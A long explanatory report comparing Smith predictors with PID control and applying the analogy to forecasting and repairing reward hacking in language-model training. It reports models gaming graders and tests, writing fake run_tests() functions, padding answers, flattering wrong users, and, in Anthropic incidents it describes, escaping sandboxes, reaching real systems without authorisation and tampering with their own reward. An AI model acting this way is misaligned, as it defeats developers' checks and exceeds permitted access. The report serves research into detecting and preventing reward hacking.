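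Ribeiro da Silva and colleagues also compared PID with model predictive control in an experiment on an electric shower with a dead time of 8 seconds and a time constant of 13.7 seconds. Model predictive control is equivalent to a filtered Smith predictor as long as the control signal stays within its limits. The first predictive tuning had a slightly higher error than PID, 114.9 compared with 108.2. A more aggressive tuning lowered the error to 107.3, less than 1 per cent below PID, but its delay margin was only 2.15 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for PID.

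Hägglund and Guzmán summarise these comparisons as showing that PID gives better results in most cases once the robustness requirements include a reasonable delay margin. Ribeiro da Silva and colleagues mostly found equal performance with robust tuning, which supports a weaker claim. But when two controllers perform equally well, engineers have good reason to choose the simpler one.

### When a predictor earns its complexity

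A PID controller is also easier to run, because plant staff know how to adjust it when the process changes, while a Smith predictor has a model to maintain as well. Morgan and McMillan also describe a problem with operator displays. A standard PID display shows the signal that the controller receives, which in a Smith predictor matches the real measurement only when the process has settled. An operator can therefore mistake a predicted temperature for a measured one.

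But the best PID settings can be hard to find. Ingimundarson and Hägglund found that for an integrating process they lie on a sharp edge, where trial and error is unlikely to reach them. Grimholt and Skogestad answer that a simple rule comes close. It takes the integral time from the time constant or the dead time, whichever gives the lower value, and sets the derivative time to a third of the dead time. The engineer then chooses one number, for the speed of the loop. But the rule needs the process gain, time constant and dead time, so an engineer who uses it has already identified the model that a simple predictor would need. A PID controller needs this model only for tuning, while a predictor uses it all the time.

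A predictor is therefore most useful where the delay is accurately known and a faster response is worth the smaller margin. Normey-Rico's example is a compressor test rig that has to hold the incoming vapour's temperature steady and change it quickly between tests. The engineers had a good estimate of the delay error and used a filtered Smith predictor.

If the dead time varies but a sensor can measure its cause, such as belt speed, the controller can update the dead time in its model. Ingimundarson and Hägglund count this among the predictor's advantages, because the dead time appears explicitly in its control law.

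Unstable processes and processes that oscillate by themselves are also good candidates for a modified predictor with an accurate model. *Predictor-Based Time Delay Control of A Hex-Jet Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2025) reports flight tests in which a Smith predictor reduced the root-mean-square error under disturbances by 36 per cent compared with the baseline controller. This shows that a predictor can help on a fast machine with a delay, but showing that it is the better choice would require a comparison with a PID controller of equal delay margin.

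## What would a predictor for reward exploits have to contain?

A Smith predictor is worth its complexity when the delay is well known and the model is good. AI developers who repair a proxy reward also face a long delay, and some researchers now forecast exploits before training starts. These forecasts would work like a Smith predictor only if they contained the same parts and developers used them in the same way. No published work appears to make this comparison. Even Wafi, who combines a Smith predictor with reinforcement learning, deals only with physical delays in a plant. The comparison is therefore only an argument by analogy.

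### The repair loop

Developers usually find an exploit after training has begun to reinforce it. They then change the proxy, for example by correcting a grader or withdrawing a task. They cannot tell whether the repair worked until they have collected and checked new output.

| Control loop | Repair of reward exploits |
|---|---|
| Process | The policy in training, with its tasks and graders |
| Control signal | Changes to the tasks, graders or training settings |
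| Measurement | The share of checked attempts that contain an exploit |
| Dead time | The time from the decision to repair until its effect shows in checked output |
| Disturbance | An exploit that the developers' model does not contain |

The dead time is the time to carry out a repair plus the time to check new output. An unforeseen exploit goes uncorrected for about that long, since developers have to notice it and then fix it.

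To work as a Smith predictor in this loop, a forecast would need five things:

1. a roughly known delay
2. a model of how this policy responds to this proxy
3. repairs that developers make on the forecast, before reports confirm it
4. a later comparison of reports with the forecast, so that only the surprise triggers more repair
5. a process that repairs do not change beyond what the model covers

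### Is the delay known?

Anthropic describes several delays in its repairs. It did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards until late in training. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments (tasks with their graders) faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge every environment that the automated review flagged, and exploits and misconfigurations began to outpace the fixes. Reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed a flag as a false alarm, which left the flawed environment in training longer.

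The repairs were also slow. In April 2026 the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments and put them back only after someone had fixed them. After security incidents that summer, it paused its riskier environments for several weeks.

These delays range from days to weeks, depending on the workload. Suppose monitors raise 50 flags a week and reviewers clear 40. After ten weeks, 100 flags are waiting, and a new one waits two and a half weeks. Repairs can lengthen this queue, because Anthropic now requires every fixed environment to pass review again before it enters another run. A predictor can handle a varying dead time if someone measures what causes it to vary, such as the speed of a conveyor belt. A team that tracked its backlog could therefore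 update the delay in its model, but that delay would not include the time an exploit had gone unnoticed.

Unlike plant operators, developers can also stop the process. An exploit does not spread while training is paused, so a month of repair takes a month of calendar time but no training steps. Developers can also undo training. When Anthropic rolled back three days of training on Mythos Preview, it removed what the model had learned in those days, whereas operators cannot return a chemical plant to an earlier state. Developers have less need of a predictor where pausing and rolling back are practical. The remaining delay is the number of training steps between an exploit's appearance and its detection, and a rollback has to reach back at least that far.

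### Does the forecast model the policy as well as the proxy?

A list of loopholes describes the proxy but not the policy that might exploit it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) includes an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, in which three frontier models were explicitly told to hack the reward. They produced 3,632 successful hacks in 409 environments, or 22 per cent of the tasks. This shows what capable models can find when told to look, but a policy in training receives no such instruction and may never try most of these hacks.

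A forecast has to combine the policy's behaviour with the judge's errors. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiply how often the starting policy produces a pattern by how often the judge, a language model that grades the answers, wrongly accepts it. Their experiments suggest that this product can identify the first exploit, but it is calculated for the start of a run and does not describe how the policy changes afterwards.

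SimHack, Deng and colleagues' simulator, is closer to a nominal model. For each training task, it stores the probabilities that the policy will answer correctly, hack or do something else. It draws simulated attempts from these probabilities, updates the probabilities as training would, and repeats this for the whole run. The update rule comes from a few earlier training runs. Developers can enter a planned task order, a learning rate and a number of attempts per task, and get a forecast of the share of attempts that will be hacks at each step.

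But Deng and colleagues do not include grader repairs among the settings they vary. To predict a repair's effect, the simulator would need information about how the policy behaves once a hack is no longer rewarded. Lyu and colleagues' calculation can represent the simplest repair, a rule that rejects one pattern outright. That pattern's acceptance rate becomes zero, and the next pattern moves up the ranking.

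### Acting on the forecast and checking it later

Deng and colleagues acted on their forecasts. They simulated a set of task orders, picked four predicted to delay hacking, and trained real models with them. Hacking took over later than with the standard orders. This meets the third requirement in one sense, because they chose the orders before any hacking appeared in the run.

SimHack does not meet the fourth requirement. It uses no observations from the run it forecasts, and the developers choose the task order once, at the start. This would correspond to a Smith predictor acting only on y0, the undelayed model output, which leaves disturbances and model errors uncorrected. Deng and colleagues later compared their forecasts with real runs, as did Lyu and colleagues, but to evaluate the method, and the differences did not trigger repairs.

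Suppose developers use a forecast that includes the comparison, and reports on hacking arrive 50 training steps late. At step 100 they repair a grader, and their model predicts that the hacking rate will fall from 12 per cent to 2 per cent by step 130. At step 120 they receive a report on step 70, which still shows 12 per cent. The model also gave 12 per cent for step 70, so they leave the grader alone. At step 180 a report on step 130 shows 5 per cent. The model predicted 2, so only the unexplained 3 percentage points call for more repair. Without the delayed prediction, a team might have repaired the grader again at step 120, because the exploit seemed to have survived the first repair.

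A second repair has no effect if it blocks the same string again, but one that raises a penalty or tightens a grader again can make the grader reject good work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in which the graders for at least 59.4 per cent of 138 hard tasks rejected correct solutions. The audit does not show that repeated repairs caused this.

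If repairs are adjustable, delay could cause the same swings as in the shower. When a team corrects a grader in proportion to an error reported θ days late, the shower equation applies, and the swings die away only if θ/λ is below π/2. If reports are ten days old, λ must be longer than 6.4 days, which limits how strong the corrections can be. A predictor could allow faster correction here. If repairs only ever close loopholes completely, a late repair lets an exploit run for longer but does not cause overshoot, so there is much less reason to use a Smith predictor.

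### Do repairs change the process?

An engineer can use the same model before and after adjusting a valve, because the adjustment does not change the length of the pipe. Repairing a proxy is different because it changes the tasks and graders the policy responds to. The hardening study found several exploits within the same tasks and concluded that blocking one can leave others open, so it recommends a new search after each repair. The policy may also adapt to the repair itself.

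A repair can also have less effect than expected. The code audit found four cases in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which a wrong solution passed. The revised version, 2.1, fixed none of them. In control terms, this is an error in the gain, because the model predicts an effect that the real process does not show. The comparison in the fourth requirement would reveal the error, but only after the full delay.

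Training in one environment can also change behavior in others. During the Mythos Preview run, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had picked up in environments whose instructions did mention one. A simulator that treated each environment separately would have missed this spread. SimHack does let success with a hack on one task raise the chance of hacking on others, though it learns these links from runs on the same pool of tasks. The Mythos Preview model also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, which a simulator would have missed if it treated that reward purely as a remedy.

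The number of repairs also matters, and a single run can include many environments that may need them. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of AI agents across 147 environments and listed reward hacks that included leaked reference answers and lookup tables. If developers repaired many environments during such a run, a model fitted beforehand would gradually stop describing the current process unless someone updated it with every fix.

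### Redesign, feedforward and prediction

Developers can anticipate an exploit without using anything like a Smith predictor. For example, in one loophole that Deng and colleagues study, the instructions describe a function called run_tests() that will check the model's program, but they do not include the function's code. The model can therefore write its own version that passes any program.

| Approach | In the shower | With the run_tests() loophole |
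|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Shorten the pipe | Make the grader ignore any test function the model writes |
| Feedforward | Watch the other taps and adjust when someone opens one | Measure how often the starting policy writes its own tests, and choose the order of tasks accordingly |
| Smith predictor | Calculate the temperature of the water entering the pipe now | Calculate the present hacking rate from old reports and the repairs made since, then check it against later reports |

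Most red-teaming leads to redesign, in which developers close the loopholes that the search finds. According to the code audit, the hardening method reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacking Terminal-Bench graders from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent. This benefit does not depend on forecasting when a policy would have found the loopholes. Developers have to deal with the remaining loopholes in some other way.

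The published forecasts fit feedforward control better than they fit the Smith predictor. Lyu and colleagues measure two causes of an exploit before training, and Deng and colleagues combine measurements of the starting policy's behaviour with the training plan. A developer who acts on either forecast responds to a measured cause before its effect appears. As in a plant, this works only for measured causes, and its accuracy depends on the model.

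Faster monitoring is another kind of redesign, because it shortens the loop. Smith recommended an early sensor in the oil blender for the same reason. Anthropic now runs a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier shortens the loop only for behaviour it can recognize.

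### The exploit nobody modelled

If the model leaves out an exploit, developers learn about it only from the reports, so the predictor cannot shorten the wait before the first repair. A Smith predictor has the same limit with disturbances its model leaves out, even if the model is otherwise perfect.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after a misconfiguration gave them internet access. In a later assessment of such incidents, the company acknowledged that auditing before release had not given warning of misalignment this severe. The failures occurred during evaluation, but Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to them. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests can now anticipate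 the failure, but they were added only after the original incidents.

Training can make an exploit more common while developers wait. If the exploit's share of attempts doubles every 20 steps and the loop takes 60 steps, it grows from 1 per cent to 8 per cent before a repair takes effect. Growth slows as the share approaches 100 per cent, but in the early phase the process is unstable in the control-engineering sense, so the original Smith predictor would not be enough. A predictor for exploits would have to include the growth in its model, as the later designs do.

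Some of the damage may also remain after the exploit is fixed. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that it knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model was willing to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward function. Closing the loopholes stops the reward for hacking, but developers may still have to roll the model back or train away the wider behaviour.

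### How neuroscientists tested a similar claim

Neuroscientists have spent three decades on a similar question about how the brain guides quick, accurate reaches even though visual feedback arrives late. *Is the cerebellum a smith predictor?* (Miall, Weir and colleagues, 1993) proposed that the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, contains two models. One rapidly predicts the sensory result of each movement (y0). The other delays a copy of this prediction (yn) until it can be compared with the real feedback. The difference between the delayed prediction and the feedback corrects the movement and also trains the first model, although Smith's original design did not include this training.

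Miall, Christensen and colleagues (2007), in *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum*, tested part of this idea with magnetic stimulation. Participants moved their right hand slowly to the right while goggles blocked their view. When they heard a sound, they had to reach quickly for a target they had seen earlier. On a random half of the trials, the researchers applied three magnetic pulses over the right side of the cerebellum before the reach began.

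If the cerebellum estimates the hand's present position, disrupting the cerebellum should make people aim from a position the hand has already left. The aiming error should reverse when the hand moves the other way and largely disappear when the hand is still, and the results fit this pattern.

| Hand before the reach | Participants | Change in initial direction |
|---|---|---|
| Moving right | 32 | 5.1° clockwise |
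| Moving left | 13 | 2.8° anticlockwise |
| Held still | 9 | 1.7°, similar to the control conditions |

The errors matched a reach planned from where the hand had been 138 milliseconds earlier, or 134 in the group moving left. The pulses also startled people into reacting about 93 milliseconds sooner. Faster reactions alone don't seem to explain the errors, because loud noises and stimulation near the ear sped up reactions by almost as much without turning the reach in the same way. Pulses over the neck and two other brain areas had smaller effects.

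The experiment supports the idea that the brain estimates the present state, but it does not show that the brain keeps a delayed copy for comparison, the feature that distinguishes a Smith predictor from some other estimators. An earlier experiment counted against the Smith predictor. In *Adaptation to visual feedback delays in manual tracking*, Miall and Jackson (2006) had seven people practise following a target with a joystick for an hour a day over five days, with visual feedback delayed by 300 milliseconds. Their errors decreased, but the rapid corrections they had made without the delay did not return. Miall and Jackson attributed the improvement to better feedforward.

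Later modelling again favoured the Smith predictor. Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, compared 11 patients with cerebellar damage with 11 healthy people as they followed an unpredictable target. The best models had no delay in the healthy group's feedback about their own movement but a delay of 141 to 183 milliseconds in the patients', as expected if the patients lacked a working Smith predictor. Zimmet and colleagues acknowledge that another kind of state predictor could also explain the healthy group's results. *The illusion of internal models in biological movement* goes further, arguing that timing problems could account for the effects of cerebellar damage without any predictive model.

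The same methods could test a forecast of reward exploits. Researchers could show the forecast to developers in a random half of training runs and give developers in the other half only the delayed reports. If the forecast works as a predictor of the present, developers without it should do too little when hacking is rising and too much when an earlier repair is already reducing hacking. When the rate is steady, the forecast should make little difference, as with the hand held still.

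A second test would change the delay. *Extrinsic and intrinsic dynamics in movement intermittency* points out that a Smith predictor must compensate accurately for the delay, so a person who uses one must adjust quickly when an experimenter changes the delay. If researchers delayed the reports further without updating the forecasting model, developers who subtracted its predictions from the reports would start making the wrong repairs, while those who used the forecast only to order tasks before training would not change the order.

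## Can red-teaming tell which exploit will appear first?

Red-teaming finds wrong answers that the grader accepts. Forecasting which exploit will appear first also requires knowing how often the policy produces each of these answers.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues turn the product of the two rates into a count. The *exposure* of a pattern is the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind in one training step:

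exposure = N × p × f.

Here N is the number of answers the policy gives per step, and p is the share of them that show the pattern at the start of training. The judge's *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of answers with the pattern that it wrongly accepts.

In one of their runs, the policy gives 256 answers per step. About 2.13 per cent of its answers skip the problem and claim on some invented authority to be correct, and the judge accepts 61 per cent of these. Another 0.59 per cent announce a proof without giving one, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of those. The exposures are

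claim of authority: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3
empty proof: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4

A red team that tested only the judge would have ranked the empty proof as the greater danger, but in training the policy exploited the claim of authority first.

### Separating the policy from the judge

The policy in these experiments, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, had to solve maths problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the reference answer and provided the only reward. A hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were really correct. Lyu and colleagues used seven judges and 14 patterns from earlier research, ranging from a lone punctuation mark to text that imitates a system message.

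Without intervention, the policy used these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few for an exploit to take hold within a run. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at every share once. The judges' false-positive rates did not depend on the share, so the researchers could pair the same flaw with one policy that used it often and another that rarely did.

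They calculated the exposures before training, then trained the policy for 300 steps in each of 36 main runs, three of which had no planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind was at least 5 percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs.

| Prediction based on | First exploit named correctly (of 12) | Accuracy score |
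|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate alone | 2 | 0.847 |

The accuracy score, AUROC, comes from the 24 runs with the four main judges. It is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern ranks above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing would score 0.5. The judge's false-positive rate scores nearly as well as exposure, probably because many patterns almost never fool a given judge and are easy to rule out, but it does much worse at picking the first exploit from the patterns that remain. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploit was neither the pattern the policy used most nor the one the judge accepted most, and only the product of use and acceptance identified it.

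A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it, with a score of 0.379. One judge was 97.9 per cent accurate, and the model it came from was 93.3 per cent accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

In the main runs, the planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect to find by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore also made six starting policies with only two planted patterns each, which together took up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. They chose each pair so that one of the two measurements pointed to the wrong pattern. The table shows the first run for each pair, with the policy's rate and then the judge's false-positive rate in brackets.

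| Exploited first | Other planted pattern | Misleading measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority (2.1%, 61%) | Empty proof (0.6%, 90%) | Judge's rate |
| Lone bracket (2.5%, 69%) | Opening phrase with no reasoning after it (0.7%, 86%) | Judge's rate |
| Empty proof (1.4%, 90%) | Imitation system message (1.9%, 30%) | Policy's rate |

The second run of each pair had the same winner, so exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six. These runs are better evidence than the planted doses in the main runs that the policy's rate matters. In the main runs, exploitation became more common as the dose rose, from none of 112 cases at the lowest dose to 2 at the middle and 7 at the highest, but the trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

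### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained on two sets of problems: hard ones, which the untrained policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, and easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven. Among the runs with planted patterns, exploitation occurred in 12 of 21 on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. An exposure of about 2 was enough for exploitation on the hard problems, though some patterns on the easy set had an exposure as high as 9.4 and were not exploited.

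The training method explains much of this difference. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) has the policy answer each problem several times, here eight, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer receives an *advantage* of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

Training reinforces an answer more strongly when its advantage is larger. An accepted answer's advantage is 2.47 if the judge accepts only that one of the eight answers, and 0.35 if it accepts seven. On a hard problem, an exploit is often the only accepted answer, while on an easy problem the judge also accepts many correct answers. In the first ten steps, an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

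An exploit must also earn more reward than the average answer, or training will not make it more common. On the easy problems, the judges that could be fooled accepted 61 to 67 per cent of all answers, so a pattern with a false-positive rate of 61 per cent would have no advantage there, however often the policy used it. When Lyu and colleagues corrected exposure for the average acceptance rate, the accuracy score rose from 0.974 to 0.993. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

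### Blocking one pattern

Developers would use such a forecast to decide what to repair. To simulate a repair, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright, and recorded new predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the judge's false-positive rate did so in none.

Two of these runs blocked the pattern that fooled the judge most often. The first exploit to appear was still the same, because it used a different pattern. A red team that had found and fixed the judge's worst flaw would not have prevented that first exploit.

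In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern that had originally come first. Another pattern replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. In one of these runs, the replacement was the next pattern in the ranking, as predicted. In the other, the predicted pattern was the imitation system message, which the judge accepted 30 per cent of the time. But the judge already accepted 26 per cent of the starting policy's answers, so this pattern had almost no advantage and never spread. The third pattern in the ranking spread instead.

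Exposure was therefore right in only one of the two runs in which the repair changed which exploit appeared first. Two runs are too few to tell how well it predicts the effect of a repair, but they show that closing one loophole may delay exploitation only briefly when the policy can find others.

### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can fail to predict what happens after the first exploit has spread. In four of the two-pattern runs, the judge's false-positive rate predicted the wrong first exploit. In three of those runs, the wrongly predicted pattern overtook the first exploit 10, 20 and 130 steps later, and had replaced it by the end of the run. Its starting exposure was at most 1.5, lower than that of any pattern the policy exploited in the main runs.

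This again happens because each answer is compared with the others in its group. Early in training, most answers are honest attempts that often fail, so an exploit that the judge accepts 61 per cent of the time scores above average. Once that exploit fills most of the group, 61 per cent becomes the average and the exploit loses its advantage. A pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 90 per cent of the time then has the advantage, provided the policy still produces it. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped producing that pattern, so the first exploit stayed.

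In all six runs where a later exploit took over from an earlier one, including two main runs and one with a blocked pattern, the later exploit had the higher false-positive rate. A red team that tests only the judge may therefore miss the first exploit but still identify the one that eventually takes over. This is a good reason to fix flaws with a high false-positive rate even when their exposure is low.

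### How far does the result reach?

Lyu and colleagues tested one small policy on one kind of maths problem. Without planted patterns, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps, so the experiments do not show how exploits emerge on their own. The 12 main runs with exploitation came from only three starting policies. All 14 patterns were known in advance, which is the most serious limit for a red team. A more capable policy may find others, and nobody can calculate the exposure of a pattern that is not on the list.

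Other experiments support the general idea that a flaw's effect depends on the policy. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added flaws to an exact checker for arithmetic problems. One version accepted any answer that contained a particular polite opening word. The policy learned to use the word but mostly kept solving the problems, so its accuracy levelled off below the normal result. Another version accepted any answer that mentioned a particular programming language. The policy began writing code with invented results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

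With a wider range of trigger phrases, the outcome depended mainly on how often the starting policy used the phrase and whether answers containing it tended to be correct. The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted slightly wrong answers on either side of the true value did less harm than one that accepted them only on one side, even though it made more errors at the start.

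In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of grader errors and concluded that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. In one case they describe, weak unit tests rewarded wrong programs throughout 800 training steps, but the policy did not learn to produce more of them. If a red team had found the flaws in those tests and predicted an exploit, the prediction would have been wrong.

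Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, give more credit to tests of the grader alone. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked an action, a task in which a program can compute exactly which reasons matter. They then degraded the grader in seven ways. For each version, they measured how often it preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average.

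These measurements and a short pilot run predicted what kind of failure would follow. One grader did not penalize irrelevant reasons, and the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one example, it cited eight factors when only three determined the decision. Another grader checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision, so nearly every answer earned full marks and the policy learned nothing from 137 of 150 training steps.

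However, the pilot run already involves the policy, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why the size of the damage varied between set-ups. They also conclude that a policy exploits a generous grader only where it can reach the rewarded behaviour. Their method predicts the type of failure a given grader will lead to, which is a different task from predicting which of 14 competing flaws in one judge a policy will exploit first.

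### Searching without a policy

Red-teaming methods differ in how much they reveal about the policy. *Fuzzing*, which tests software by feeding it many deliberately awkward inputs, reveals nothing about the policy. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed three kinds of grader with bugs built in on purpose. The graders accepted 83 per cent of the incorrect maths answers, 87 per cent of the incorrect software commands and 56 per cent of the incorrect programs.

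Ray then added checks one at a time. For maths, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false positives from 100 of 120 to 28. A check for contradictory answers made no difference, and a stricter comparison of numbers removed the remaining 28. For programs, ignoring printed output cut the false positives from 55 of 100 to 26, and hidden tests removed the remaining 26. Adding checks one at a time shows engineers which repairs are worth making.

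In 100 trials each for maths and software commands, random search always found an exploit in the buggy grader within four attempts and never found one in the repaired grader. But the search was narrow, because all the trials drew on a fixed set of answer templates and the new checks addressed the kinds of bug that the fuzzer was built to produce. Ray did not train a language model against either version, so the results do not show which bug a model would have found first.

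A language model can search more freely than a fuzzer. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* searched 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks for incorrect program changes that would pass the tests, and found one for 28.5 per cent of the tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated procedure then repaired 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. But 61.9 per cent of the tests that a language model wrote for such repairs were defective and rejected the correct solution, so a careless repair would have replaced one grading error with another.

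Gupta and Joshi also describe *AdvJudge-Zero*, in which Li, Wu and Liu collected short strings that made an AI judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. This prevented all eight training collapses that such strings had previously caused. A fresh search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75 to 31 per cent of the time, but the policy did not exploit these flaws enough to collapse during those runs.

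### Training an attacker

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use reinforcement learning to search for exploits in a *reward model*, a network that has learned from human preferences to score answers. Their Hacker, a language model, earns reward for high scores and for evading a second network, the Auditor, which learns to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The search covers agreeing with users who are wrong, padding answers and gaming the tests in programming tasks.

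While the real policy trains, the Auditor reduces the reward for any answer that looks like an exploit. This repair leaves the reward model unchanged. Beigi and colleagues compared it with a more ordinary repair, retraining the reward model once on the Hacker's answers. The table gives their results for a policy with 8 billion parameters.

| Behaviour | Before reinforcement learning | No defence | Reward model retrained once | Auditor |
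|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user who is wrong | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Games the programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Both repairs reduced test gaming, but neither eliminated it. Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model. The figures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because they do not separate new exploits from old ones that survived the repair.

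The Hacker partly forecasts the policy's behaviour, since both start from the same fine-tuned model. The policy could therefore probably learn the exploits that the Hacker finds. But the Hacker is rewarded for evading the Auditor, which steers it towards exploits that are hard to detect, and an ordinary policy may find simpler ones first. Beigi and colleagues do not test whether the Hacker and an ordinary policy discover exploits in the same order.

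A search confined to one kind of task can miss effects elsewhere. After a Hacker was trained only to game programming tests, it also gave in to mistaken users in 58.7 per cent of cases, up from 36.2 per cent before training, although it earned no reward for doing so.

### Watching what models do unprompted

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often models exploit flaws when nobody asks them to. Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on long tasks with files and software tools, such as tracing a fault through log files. The tasks had honest solutions, but they also offered shortcuts, such as reading a file that held the answers or inventing an intermediate result. Thaman then used automatic rules to search the records of each run for exploits.

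The models took these shortcuts in 0 to 13.9 per cent of cases. Two DeepSeek models show the policy's role especially well, because they share their architecture and initial training. The one later trained mainly to imitate good examples used exploits in 0.6 per cent of cases, while the one later trained by reinforcement learning used them in 13.9 per cent. Both faced the same loopholes, so a list of those loopholes could not have predicted the difference.

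Thaman then hardened the environments in four ways. Each helped by itself, and the combination worked best.

| Repair | Share of runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Vary file names or intermediate values | 5.2% |
| Verify each step | 4.4% |
| Remove files that give away answers | 4.1% |
| Protect the grader and make it stricter | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The models still completed about 83 per cent of the tasks, so the repairs did not make honest work noticeably harder.

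In a separate test, Thaman made the tasks harder and left the loopholes unchanged. All 13 models then used exploits more often. Two Claude models that had used none on the standard tasks used them in 1.8 and 1.2 per cent of cases, although an increase this small in any single model could be due to chance. Lyu and colleagues also found that exploits became more common when it was harder to succeed honestly, so a red team that tests only easy tasks may underestimate how often models will use them.

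None of the 13 models was trained in the hardened environments, so the 0.8 per cent figure applies to models that had no opportunity to learn new exploits after the repairs. Thaman expects hardening to become less effective as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

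## Can the timing and frequency of exploits be forecast?

Exposure can indicate which exploit a policy will find first, but not the training step at which hacking will take over or how often users will see it after release. Two systems from 2026 forecast this timing and frequency. SimHack, a simulator that Deng and colleagues built at Google, forecasts when hacking will dominate a training run before the run starts. OpenAI's deployment simulation forecasts how often a finished model will misbehave after release.

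### How SimHack simulates a training run

Deng and colleagues define the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the policy's attempts are hacks. If a run never reaches this level, they count its last step as the onset. Runs with identical settings reach onset at different steps, largely because the policy happens to make different attempts in each run. SimHack therefore forecasts a distribution of onsets instead of a single step.

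The starting hacking rate by itself is a poor predictor of when onset occurs. In one comparison, the policy that hacked more often before training took longer to reach onset. With the same starting policy, onset also shifted when the researchers changed the task order, the learning rate or the number of attempts per task. They call a set of these choices a *recipe*.

SimHack stores the probabilities of correct, hacking and other behaviour in a table with one row per training task. The researchers filled in the first version of the table for the run_tests() loophole by having the starting policy attempt every task 1,024 times.

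At each simulated step, SimHack looks up which tasks the recipe schedules and draws a set number of attempts for each, using the chances in its row. If the policy hacks a task 1 per cent of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 15 per cent chance of containing at least one hack, and a group of 64 has a 47 per cent chance. Training cannot reinforce a hack that never occurs, so luck matters a great deal while hacks are rare. Deng and colleagues give the same reason for why more attempts per task could lead to an earlier onset in their real runs.

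SimHack then uses the attempts to update the table. It scores each attempt much as GRPO does, by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

For each task, SimHack also keeps an offset, Δ, which starts at zero and shifts the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of hacking and the chance of "other". A second offset does the same for correct solutions. Apart from some smoothing, the update is

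Δ_new = Δ + η(AΔ + b),

where η follows the learning rate. Both A and b depend on the scored attempts from all tasks in the step. A strengthens or weakens a tendency that training has already produced. The term b adds a new push, for example when a successful hack on one task makes hacking likelier on another.

If a policy starts out hacking a task 1 per cent of the time and solving it 19 per cent, and the offset for correct solutions stays at zero, a hacking offset of 1 raises the hacking rate to 2.7 per cent, an offset of 3 raises it to 17 per cent and an offset of 5 to 60 per cent. Equal increases in the offset add little while hacking is rare and much more later, so hacking can look negligible for a long time and then quickly become dominant.

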